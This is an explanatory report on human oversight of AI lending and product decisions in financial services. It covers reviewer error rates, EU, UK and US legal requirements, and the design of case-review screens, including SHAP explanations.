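# Human oversight of AI lending and product decisions in financial services: what supervisors can see, what they can change, and whether it catches errors

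## How AI makes lending and product decisions, and who watches it

Human oversight of AI in financial services means that people watch automated decisions about loans, prices and financial products, and step in when those decisions go wrong. Lenders use software to decide who gets a loan, how much and at what interest rate, and banks and brokers use it to recommend investments. The software ranges from fixed if-then rules to machine-learning models, which learn from past loans what kind of applicant tends to default. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, which a firm has to assign to particular people who monitor the system and intervene when they see a risk. The paper judges the effectiveness of oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

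### One application, from form to decision

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how German banks handle applications for consumer loans, such as €10,000 to buy a car. It draws on a roundtable with 13 experts and 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, and the others came from places such as the credit bureau Schufa, debt-counselling services and BaFin, the German financial regulator. The account covers loans of up to about one million euros. Banks involve more people in decisions on larger loans.

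The customer enters income and outgoings into a form, alone on a website or with an adviser at a branch. The bank adds its own data, such as the customer's account history, and obtains a score from a credit bureau, which reflects factors such as missed payments and the number of outstanding loans. The bank's own system then combines all this into a creditworthiness rating. If that system is a statistical model, the rating amounts to an estimated probability of default, say 4%.

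In addition to the score, the lender applies policy rules, such as a minimum age or a ban on lending to anyone in insolvency proceedings. Management sets these rules, IT staff program them, and a good score does not override them. The lender then applies a cut-off, the risk above which it stops lending. If the bank earns €500 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €5,000 on one that defaults, it breaks even at a default probability of 500/5,500, or about 9%. The applicant at 4% is well below this cut-off, but for someone at 8.5%, a small mistake in the data would be enough to change the decision.

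In the banks that Züger and colleagues studied, staff see the system's result as a traffic light. Green means the front desk should generally approve the loan, and red means it should refuse. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so a risk analyst looks at further criteria and decides largely independently of the system.

According to the interviewees, these systems all followed rules and none used machine learning. Front-line staff called them AI, but managers explained that they were not. A learned model poses much the same oversight problem, except that nobody wrote down its rules.

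Credit limits, prices and investment advice follow the same sequence of data, score, rules and threshold. For a credit card, the system sets a limit based on estimated risk and income, and may refer large increases to a person. For pricing, it sorts applicants into risk bands, each with its own interest rate. Investment software scores a questionnaire about savings, goals and tolerance for losses, matches the customer to a portfolio, and should stop when a product is too risky given the customer's answers. Unlike a yes-or-no loan decision, an interest rate can be slightly too high, and the customer who pays it may never find out.

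### The people around the system

A **reviewer** checks individual cases and may change the AI's recommendation. In the German banks, front-desk advisers and risk analysts both do this. Advisers mostly catch bad inputs, which occur when applicants misread the form or have circumstances it has no field for. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a plain-language account of the same project by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, adds that advisers have no authority over clear green or red recommendations outside exceptional cases. Risk analysts handle the cases the system cannot settle.

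One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the system recorded him as having no income and would always have refused him. Another interviewee recalled parents on parental leave who got a home loan only because a colleague processed it by hand. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and argue that earlier lists of human roles in automated decisions leave it out. The legal literature also describes a resilience role, in which a person takes over when a system breaks down. Züger and colleagues extend this role to "yellow light" cases, where the system works properly but gives an uncertain result.

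The same freedom can hurt applicants. One adviser described sound business customers whom the credit department turned down because somebody remembered an earlier default in their industry. The study relies on interviews, so it shows how highly bank staff value their own judgement, but it did not test whether loans turned out better with reviewers. It also found that many reviewers did not understand the system they were checking, including whether it used rules or machine learning. HIIG warns that this can lead staff to accept recommendations uncritically or to doubt them too much.

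A **supervisor**, here meaning someone inside the firm rather than a public authority, monitors the whole system and can intervene in it. The supervisor's job is to catch problems that don't show up in any single file, such as approvals that jump after a software update or refusals that double in one region. This role was the weak point in the German study, where nobody had a complete view of the process from data entry to decision. Züger and colleagues suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and explain it to the others.

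**Independent risk staff**, who neither sell loans nor build the model, test it before use and again later for faulty data, bad assumptions and drift, which is the loss of accuracy when applicants or the economy change. In the United States, their work on credit models follows guidance that three banking agencies revised in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued its version as *Model Risk Management* (2026). Internal auditors check whether everyone else did their job.

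An **examiner** is an official of a financial regulator, such as BaFin or the OCC, who inspects the firm for weak controls and breaches of law. Examiners can rarely help an individual applicant.

Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do damage, systemic oversight tracks patterns across many outputs and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. One person can work in several layers. For example, a risk analyst might overturn an applicant's refusal and also report that the system keeps misreading parental leave, which can help later applicants.

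### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

These people can be more or less closely involved in the decision. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence", following a presidential order. The framework is aimed mainly at generative AI and AI agents, but its terms can also describe oversight of credit scoring. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the two main terms. **Human-in-the-loop** means a person reviews and approves an output before it takes effect. **Human-on-the-loop** means the system acts by itself while a person actively monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

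A supervisor who may stop the system but sees refusals only in a monthly report is not on the loop in any useful sense, because they lack the "practical ability" to intervene in time. That arrangement is closer to what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls "over the loop", where people set the objectives and review aggregate performance.

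At a lender with 1,000 applications a day, in-the-loop oversight means that staff open all 1,000 files, and the danger is that they stop reading them. With on-the-loop oversight, a supervisor monitors decisions as they are made and can halt them, but will probably miss a single unjust refusal. With over-the-loop oversight, managers set the cut-off and read the quarterly default figures, by which time any harm has happened. A bank can combine all three. The traffic-light system does so if yellow cases go to an analyst, a supervisor monitors the green and red ones, and the board reviews the totals.

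Naming a reviewer on the file does not show which level of oversight a firm has in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EDPS, the data-protection authority for EU institutions, argues that a decision is in effect automated if the person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. An employee who accepts every approval the system recommends without reviewing it is formally in the loop but adds nothing to the decision.

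### Errors by the system and errors by the reviewer

A lending system can make two kinds of error. A **bad approval**, which some papers call a Type I error, is a loan to a borrower who then defaults. A **wrong refusal**, which the same papers call a Type II error, turns away an applicant who would have repaid. Bad approvals show up in the accounts as missed payments, but wrong refusals mostly leave no trace because a rejected applicant has no chance to repay the loan. A bank that counts only its defaults will therefore underestimate its errors.

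Some defaults are also due to chance. If the model correctly gives each of 100 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about four will default, and no reviewer could have picked them out from the same information. A reviewer can hope to catch only the cases where the system lacked or misread a fact, such as the severance payment.

Reviewers also make two kinds of error of their own. The first is **automation bias**, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. The EDPS paper cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experience did not protect them. Reviewers may also follow the system out of fear, because an employee who wrongly overrides it has to explain the decision, while one who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the system.

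**Algorithm aversion** is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) drew on ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time, and found that people seldom changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them. They may have been attached to their own answers more than distrustful of machines, but the effect on the applicant is the same. A loan officer may show both tendencies, accepting the system's advice on a hundred ordinary files without much scrutiny and then overruling it on a restaurant's application because of a strong personal belief about restaurants.

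### When review reduces errors

Whether human review helps depends on two rates. The **detection rate** is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that reviewers correct. The **false override rate** is the share of its right decisions that they wrongly change. An override is any human decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. Both rates come from signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how well people pick a signal out of noise, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to oversight. Reporting only the detection rate is misleading. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test of people who check AI work rewards suspicion if it counts only the errors they catch.

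In an invented but plausible case, an AI makes 10,000 loan decisions and gets 500 (5%) wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of those, which removes 200 errors. They also change 3% of the 9,500 right decisions, which adds 285 errors. The review costs the lender money and raises the total from 500 errors to 585.

In general, with an error rate *e*, a detection rate *d* and a false override rate *f*, review reduces errors only if

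*e · d > (1 − e) · f*

In the example, the left side is 0.02, so *f* has to stay below 0.02/0.95, or about 2.1%. The reviewers' 3% is above that limit.

The same calculation can be done from the override log. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) covers a different problem, when to overrule the most common of several answers, but its formula also applies here. The change in accuracy is the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced, divided by all cases. The reviewers made 485 overrides, which corrected 200 errors and introduced 285, so accuracy changed by (200 − 285)/10,000, a loss of 0.85 percentage points. Only 41% of the overrides were right, and for a yes-or-no decision, more than half must be right to improve accuracy. Prices and limits are harder to assess this way because an override can replace one wrong figure with another.

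The better the AI, the less room reviewers have. With detection held at 40%:

| AI's error rate | Wrong decisions in 10,000 | Errors corrected | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 10% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 2.1% |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 0.4% |

The top row supports using the yellow light. Whether review helps depends on the error rate among the files reviewers see, and a system that refers its doubtful cases sends them files with a higher error rate. Reviewers who would make results worse across all 10,000 decisions can be useful on the few hundred hardest ones, provided the system is more likely to be wrong on the cases it flags as doubtful.

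The reviewers in the example do better than chance. In signal detection theory, *d′* measures the ability to tell right from wrong decisions. It is the distance between the rates at which reviewers change wrong and right decisions, on the scale of the normal distribution. Zero is chance, and these reviewers score about 1.6. But they overrule too readily for a system that is right 95% of the time. If they had the same skill but required stronger evidence before overruling, they might wrongly change only 1% of right decisions and catch 24% of wrong ones. They would catch fewer mistakes, but total errors would fall to 474, because they would remove 121 and add 95.

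*Beyond AI advice* found something similar in real data. In one arrangement, a person received the AI's advice before giving a final answer. In the other, a person and the AI answered independently, and a second person decided when they disagreed. When the AI was wrong and the two disagreed, this tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for the person with advice. The tiebreaker arrangement was still more accurate overall because it rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers, which far outnumbered its wrong ones.

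The arithmetic so far gives every error the same weight, although lenders lose more from some errors than from others. In the earlier example, the bank loses €5,000 on a default and earns €500 on a repaid loan. If all 200 corrections stopped bad approvals and all 285 mistakes turned away good customers, the bank would save €1,000,000 and forgo €142,500. It would be €857,500 better off despite making 85 more errors than before. That figure leaves out the loss to the 285 people who would have repaid but were refused a loan.

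## Choosing how closely a person must be involved

A lender setting up oversight has to decide how many cases a person will see before the decision takes effect. It can require a reviewer to sign off on every decision, let the system decide most cases and refer the rest to a reviewer, or let the system decide every case while a supervisor monitors the results.

In draft guidance of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets common standards for financial regulators worldwide, suggested that firms choose how closely to involve a person based on the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. Firms could also weigh cost and technical feasibility. The FSB's example of a decision that a person should always approve is a health insurance claim, where accuracy matters more than speed. Its example of less involvement is a chatbot that brings in an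 employee when a customer sounds frustrated. The FSB classifies the referral of low-confidence cases as "human-on-the-loop". But when an application goes to an analyst, a person is in the loop for that customer, because nothing happens until the analyst decides.

### What the choice depends on

The consequence of a mistake includes the customer's loss, which may be far larger than the lender's. Reversibility is how much of that loss the firm can still undo once it discovers the mistake. Autonomy is how far the system can proceed without a person acting. A program that sends refusal letters has more autonomy than one that drafts them for an adviser.

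How much human review is practical depends on how many decisions a lender makes and how quickly it must make them. At 15 minutes a file, reviewing 1,000 applications a day takes 250 hours, or about 36 reviewers working seven-hour days. If the system refers only 8% of the files to a person, six reviewers can spend half an hour on each. A mortgage applicant can wait a few days for a second look, but the bank has to block a suspicious card payment within seconds.

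The earlier condition for useful review, *e · d > (1 − e) · f*, treated all errors alike. Putting money on them makes it possible to compare products. Reviewing a case is worth the cost if

*p · d · L − (1 − p) · f · M > c*

Here *p* is the chance that the system has misread the case, *d* is the detection rate, and *f* is the false override rate. *L* is the loss that a correction prevents, *M* is the loss from changing a right decision, and *c* is the cost of the review. *L* is lower when a decision can be reversed, because a mistake that the lender can fix next week causes the customer only a week's trouble.

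Suppose 5% of the mortgage refusals a system makes are wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of these but also overturn 2% of the correct refusals. A wrongly refused buyer loses €10,000 in fees and the higher price of the next house, and lending to someone the system rightly refused costs €5,000 on average. Per refusal, review then saves €200 by correcting errors and loses €95 by overturning correct decisions. The net gain is €105, against perhaps €40 for the reviewer's time. For a cut to a credit-card limit, a wrong cut might cost €200 and wrongly reversing a correct one €100. At the same rates, review is worth only €2.10 per cut, less than five minutes of a reviewer's time would cost. But if the system refers only the doubtful cuts, and 30% of those are wrong, review is worth €22.60 per referred cut.

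These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on whose losses are included in *L*. A bank that counts only its own €3,000 of lost profit on the mortgage gets €60 − €95, so review loses money even before the bank pays the reviewer. The buyer's loss does not appear in the bank's accounts, so lawmakers have a good reason not to leave the choice to lenders alone.

### A mortgage refusal, a credit-limit cut and a product recommendation

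| | Mortgage refusal | Credit-limit cut | Product recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | High | Usually small, sometimes severe | From trivial to the loss of retirement savings |
| Reversibility | Low once the seller finds another buyer | High for the limit, low for a missed payment | Low once the investment has lost money |
| Volume | Low | Very high | High |
| Autonomy | The refusal ends the application | The cut takes effect by itself | The customer has to accept |
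| Time available | Days | Hours | Usually days |
| Suitable involvement | A person on every refusal | Monitoring, with referral of severe cuts | Monitoring, with referral of risky advice |

For the **mortgage refusal**, nearly every factor favours having a person review each case. But reviewing only refusals, while it reduces wrong refusals, can add bad approvals and cannot remove any. The lender therefore needs to track how the loans that reviewers approved turn out, and should also have someone check a sample of the automatic approvals.

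For the **credit-limit cut**, staff cannot practically approve every case. If a card issuer rescores two million accounts overnight and cuts the limit on 20,000 of them, spending five minutes on each would occupy 238 people for a day. A customer in financial trouble may also spend up to the old limit while the cut awaits approval. A supervisor can instead hold the whole batch if it is much larger than usual, and the system can refer cuts to a person if they would leave someone unable to pay regular bills. Customers also need a quick way to reach a person who can restore the limit, although none of these measures can help with a payment the card has already declined, such as one for medicine.

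Customers make the final choice on a **product recommendation**, but this is weak protection because people ask for advice when they cannot judge the product themselves. A firm could monitor ordinary recommendations in bulk and refer to a person those where the customer's answers contradict each other or where most of their savings would go into one risky fund. A person should approve any recommendation the customer cannot get out of later, such as an annuity bought with a pension pot.

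The level of human involvement can change over time. The FSB draft suggests setting performance-based triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. For example, a lender might have a person review every case in the first month of a new model, then move to referral if the model performs well. The draft also treats closer human oversight as one way to compensate for a model that nobody can fully explain.

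### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

In the European Union, the main rule already in force is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, whether the software learned its rules or a bank employee wrote them.

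Three exceptions allow a firm to automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A lender may therefore either give a person real influence over each decision, so that it is no longer solely automated, or automate under an exception and provide a person on request. A lender that only has someone handle appeals still needs an exception, because the original refusal is automated. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use, so a lender that relies on it should check the current wording.

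The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the reach of Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after the credit bureau Schufa supplied a poor score. She asked Schufa for the data behind the score. Schufa explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

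The court disagreed and held that producing the score is an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's final step counted, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the bureau would have had no duty to explain it.

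Under the judgment, a lender's decision can still fall under Article 22 even if an employee is involved at the end of the process. In the German traffic-light system, an adviser who has no authority over a red light draws strongly on the system's output, while an analyst who works through a yellow case largely independently may not. The court did not say how much independent judgment is enough. Its ruling also concerned a score that one company passed to another. It is less settled whether the same reasoning covers a score that a bank calculates for its own staff, though a cautious bank would assume that it does.

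Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which countries had to apply through national law from 20 November 2026, also lets consumers demand human intervention whenever automated processing plays a part in assessing their creditworthiness, even if the decision is not solely automated. This includes a review of the assessment and of the lending decision. The directive excludes loans secured on a home, so the refused mortgage applicant still depends on the GDPR.

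### What the AI Act will add in December 2027

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Leaseurope, the trade body for the European leasing industry, notes that these include AI used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. An AI model that evaluates a customer before a mortgage refusal or credit-limit cut will normally be high-risk, but models used for company loans or investment recommendations are not. The Act also excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so it may not cover the rule-based systems at the banks in the German study, even though the GDPR does.

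The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act because late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than lawmakers expected. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the listed high-risk uses, which include credit scoring. The delay covers both articles on human oversight. A system already in use before that date will come under the rules only once its design changes significantly.

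Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it does not work as expected, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The article does not require a person to approve each loan, and it requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identifications.

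Article 26 requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes. Article 27 also requires the lender to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, and the assessment must describe how human oversight will work.

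A lender that buys its model may find these duties hard to meet. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on hiring systems built around another company's general-purpose model. They argue in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a deployer may struggle to keep oversight meaningful when technical information doesn't reach it. A bank that knows little about a credit model it bought has the same difficulty.

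The 2026 amendments to the European Union regulation also softened a general duty on training. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support this knowledge, a change made partly to reduce the burden on small companies. Article 26 still requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be competent and trained.

Under the EU's MiFID II rules, an investment firm that gives advice through an automated system remains fully responsible for assessing whether a product suits the customer. The rules do not require an employee to look at each recommendation.

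### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which the UK had inherited from the EU, with four new articles in the UK's version of the GDPR. Articles 22A to 22D have applied since February 2026. A lender no longer has to fit an automated loan decision into one of the three exceptions, provided it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and offers safeguards. These require it to tell the customer about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention.

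Stricter rules still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health, religion or ethnic origin. This could matter to lenders that analyse current accounts, because payments to a clinic or a church may reveal a person's health or religion.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. The government can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful. SCHUFA does not bind UK courts, because the judgment came after Brexit, but they may take it into account. The Act's emphasis on profiling leads to a question similar to the one in SCHUFA, about how much of the decision the score had already settled.

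For the three example decisions, UK law is thus more permissive about automating the initial decision, but similar in what it requires when someone objects. A lender may let software refuse the mortgage, but an applicant who objects must be able to reach a person.

### The United States

No general federal law in the United States requires a person to decide a loan application. Lenders must give refused applicants reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. The closest thing to a federal standard on overseeing credit models is the guidance that the banking agencies issued on 17 April 2026 (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how banks handled models since 2011, and retired the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

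The new guidance is much looser. It "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", as quoted in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on breaches of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The guidance is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and at smaller ones whose models are unusually important or complex. The agencies also dropped the explicit expectations about boards and annual model reviews.

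The guidance covers only some of what lenders would call AI. It counts statistical scorecards and machine-learning systems that predict default as models, but not fixed if-then rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, even where a bank uses them to summarise applications. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), also by a consultancy, notes that this boundary is hard to draw in practice because agents often contain traditional models. Banks still have to control the excluded tools through their general risk management. The agencies have announced a request for information on these tools, and OCC examiners can now use the OCC's November 2026 framework.

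SR 26-2 focuses mostly on the independent staff who test models. It expects "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the skill and standing to force changes, but does not expect a person to review each application. According to CRA, the guidance describes model risk as "adverse financial consequences", whereas SR 11-7 also mentioned poor strategic decisions and reputational damage. A wrong refusal costs the bank a little profit but may prevent the applicant from buying a house, so a bank that follows the new definition closely will put little effort into finding wrong refusals. CRA advises counting non-financial harm too, since breaches of fair-lending law can become expensive.

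Some states have tried to go further. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that would have let people appeal adverse automated decisions, including those on loans, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature first delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027 and keeps a right to human review where commercially reasonable. A lender with customers in Colorado should confirm the final wording and date before designing its review process around them, because the state has changed both before.

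### When a person's involvement is more than nominal

The European texts agree fairly closely on what a reviewer needs. The data-protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on Article 22 require more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Article 26 of the AI Act adds training and support. The FSB draft calls for the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, while the legal texts leave out incentive. The draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. Without such measures, employees who have to justify overriding the AI but not accepting its decisions will learn to accept them.

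By these criteria, the front-desk adviser facing a red light in a German bank lacks the necessary authority. The risk analyst with a yellow case has authority, but may lack the necessary competence if, like many of the reviewers in that study, they do not understand the system they are checking. Reviewers also need enough time, although none of these texts sets a minimum. A reviewer who handles 200 files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, and it is hard to believe that anyone considers all the relevant data in that time.

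The FSB draft also recommends looking for reviewers who always approve what an AI agent recommends. The same check works for credit decisions, but it needs enough cases. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and a competent reviewer catches 40% of its errors and wrongly overrides 0.4% of its correct decisions. That reviewer will override about 0.8% of files. The chance of no overrides in a day of 200 files is one in five, so one such day is weak evidence. In 2,000 files, the chance is below one in a million. A bank that finds no overrides in that many files should conclude that either the reviewer is much less active or the AI makes fewer mistakes than it assumed.

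### Whether to keep reviewing every case

In 2026, several people in and around financial regulation began to doubt that checking individual outputs can control AI. In February, Jakubowski reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (2026) that industry participants had warned the Bank of England that the model was failing as generative AI and agents moved into core processes. In May, executives of the Bank of England and the FSB questioned the human in the loop as a governance tool and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026).

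In *Agents of change*, a speech at a conference in June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that current rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, and that relying on a person for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be needed. Her examples were agents that trade in financial markets or make payments for consumers, where one instruction can set off a series of actions. A mortgage refusal is a single decision that can wait for a person to review it, so the speech is weak evidence against human review in such cases.

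The case for accountability does carry over to lending in one respect. Suppose a software update makes a lender wrongly refuse an extra 2% of its 1,000 daily applicants, and 20 reviewers share the files. Each reviewer sees one more odd refusal than usual and ignores it. A person who is responsible for the whole system and watches the totals sees 20 more refusals. Having a reviewer on every file can also falsely reassure managers, because reviewing individual files doesn't show anyone the totals.

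But totals are a poor way to find the errors that reviewers are best placed to catch. The man with the severance payment had no income on record, so his refusal would have appeared sound in any report, and an accountable executive would not have known to correct it.

Appeals, which supporters of lighter review can cite as a safeguard, help only the customers who make them. If 10 of every 100 wrongly refused applicants appeal and eight succeed, 92 errors remain. Reviewers who checked every refusal and caught 40% of the errors would leave 60. They would also wrongly change some correct refusals. Whether catching more errors justifies those mistakes depends on how well real reviewers perform, which the trials described later have measured. A lender that relies on appeals may also hear least from the applicants who least understand why it refused them.

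The FSB itself kept approval of individual actions in its final guidance, published on 15 October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, reports that after consultation the FSB called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that determine when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB also removed a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

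For lending, this favours having a named person accountable for the whole system in every case, and a reviewer wherever a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. Mortgage refusals are few enough for a person to examine each one properly. Credit limit cuts and routine recommendations are too numerous for that, and if a lender sends them all to reviewers, they will mostly sign off without checking. An accountable executive alone also does not meet the legal duty in the EU and the UK, where an applicant refused by software can ask for a review of the file by someone able to change the decision.

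## What the case reviewer sees on screen

Reviewers with the authority to change a decision still have to notice that it is wrong. They rely mostly on the case screen, the software page that opens with each file. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) modelled the screen in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* on the tools of professional risk analysts. It shows the model's score, a bar chart of the inputs that pushed the score up or down, a few written reasons and a summary of the case. A lender's screen also needs the applicant's documents, any policy rules that apply and a form for overrides.

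### The parts of the screen

The simplest part is the **recommendation** to approve, refuse or refer. A reviewer can compare it with their own reading of the file, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. With the 9% cut-off from the earlier example, applicants with a 1% and an 8.5% chance of default both get "approve". Many American mortgage lenders work with categories like these. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports that the underwriting software of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, returns results such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" or "Ineligible".

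The **score** shows how close the decision was, so a score near the cutoff gives the reviewer a reason to check the figures. But the score alone doesn't show how reliable it is. Suppose the lender trained its model on 50,000 office clerks and 40 violin makers. A clerk and a violin maker may both get a risk score of 8.5%, although the violin maker's real risk could be from 3% to 20%. The screen can show that range or flag applicants who are unlike those in the training data.

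A risk estimate with a narrow range can still be wrong if an input is wrong. The man with the severance payment had no income on record, and a learned model would probably have given him a high risk with a narrow range, because many past borrowers without income defaulted.

Knowing where the AI tends to go wrong also helps reviewers. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake this AI made, or settling borderline grades. A credit screen could help reviewers look for likely mistakes with a line such as "this model often misreads parental leave".

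**Reason codes** are short standard phrases, such as "income too low for the amount requested", that lenders also use in letters to refused applicants. A reviewer can check each phrase against the file. If the code is "no regular income" but a bank statement shows a monthly salary, the code is obviously wrong. However, the same phrase may appear whether the applicant earns too little or the income field is empty, and the list usually includes only a few reasons, even if a dozen smaller ones together decided the case.

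Some systems now replace the codes with written sentences. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a language model turned the three most influential inputs for each prediction into a short explanation. The model was instructed to add to the calculated reasons without replacing them, which reduces the risk of invented reasons. A reviewer who reads only the finished text cannot tell which parts came from the prediction model and which from the language model.

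The **source documents**, such as payslips, bank statements and the application form, are the only part of the screen that doesn't come from the lender's own system. Reviewers use them to find inputs that the system misread. Reading them takes time, so it helps to show each figure next to the document it came from, for example "monthly income €0, from field 14 of the form, no payslip attached". The documents don't help with facts that nobody asked about. If the form has no field for severance pay, the applicant may never upload the severance agreement.

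**Policy flags** show which of the lender's rules the application has triggered, such as the insolvency ban. The reviewer can catch a flag that belongs to another person with the same name, or one that should have expired. An empty flag box looks the same whether the applicant passed the checks or the checks failed to run, so the screen should distinguish the two.

On the **override form**, the reviewer enters a different decision and a reason for it. Requiring a reason makes the reviewer name a fact and lets a supervisor later distinguish "payslip contradicts recorded income" from "I know this industry". It also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which a lender can offset by asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements too. Some forms allow a partial override. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave half of the lenders in an experiment a slider that let them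 add their own judgement to the credit score.

### How SHAP and LIME give each input a weight

The bar chart on the screen usually comes from a **feature-based explanation**, a calculation of how much each input raised or lowered a single score. SHAP and LIME are the two best-known methods.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It reveals the inputs to the model one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. Suppose the average applicant has a 5% risk of default. The model gives 9% if it has only this applicant's income, 8% if it has only her missed payments, and 20% if it has both. Income adds 4 percentage points if it comes first (from 5% to 9%) and 12 if it comes second (from 8% to 20%). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 8 points. The same calculation for missed payments gives (3 + 11)/2 = 7.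 Together they account for the full 15-point difference between the average applicant and this one.

For *d* inputs, the value of input *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs. *v(S)* is the model's average output when only the inputs in *S* are known, and |*S*| is how many inputs *S* contains. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets, so the software has to approximate the sum.

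The software also needs a value to stand in for any input that is still "unknown". Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the method that choose this value differently. Some use a fixed value such as zero or the average, while others draw values from past applicants. The choice can hide an error from the reviewer. If the software treats unknown income as zero, and the system has wrongly recorded a man's income as zero, revealing the recorded figure changes nothing. Income then gets a weight of zero and drops out of the bar chart.

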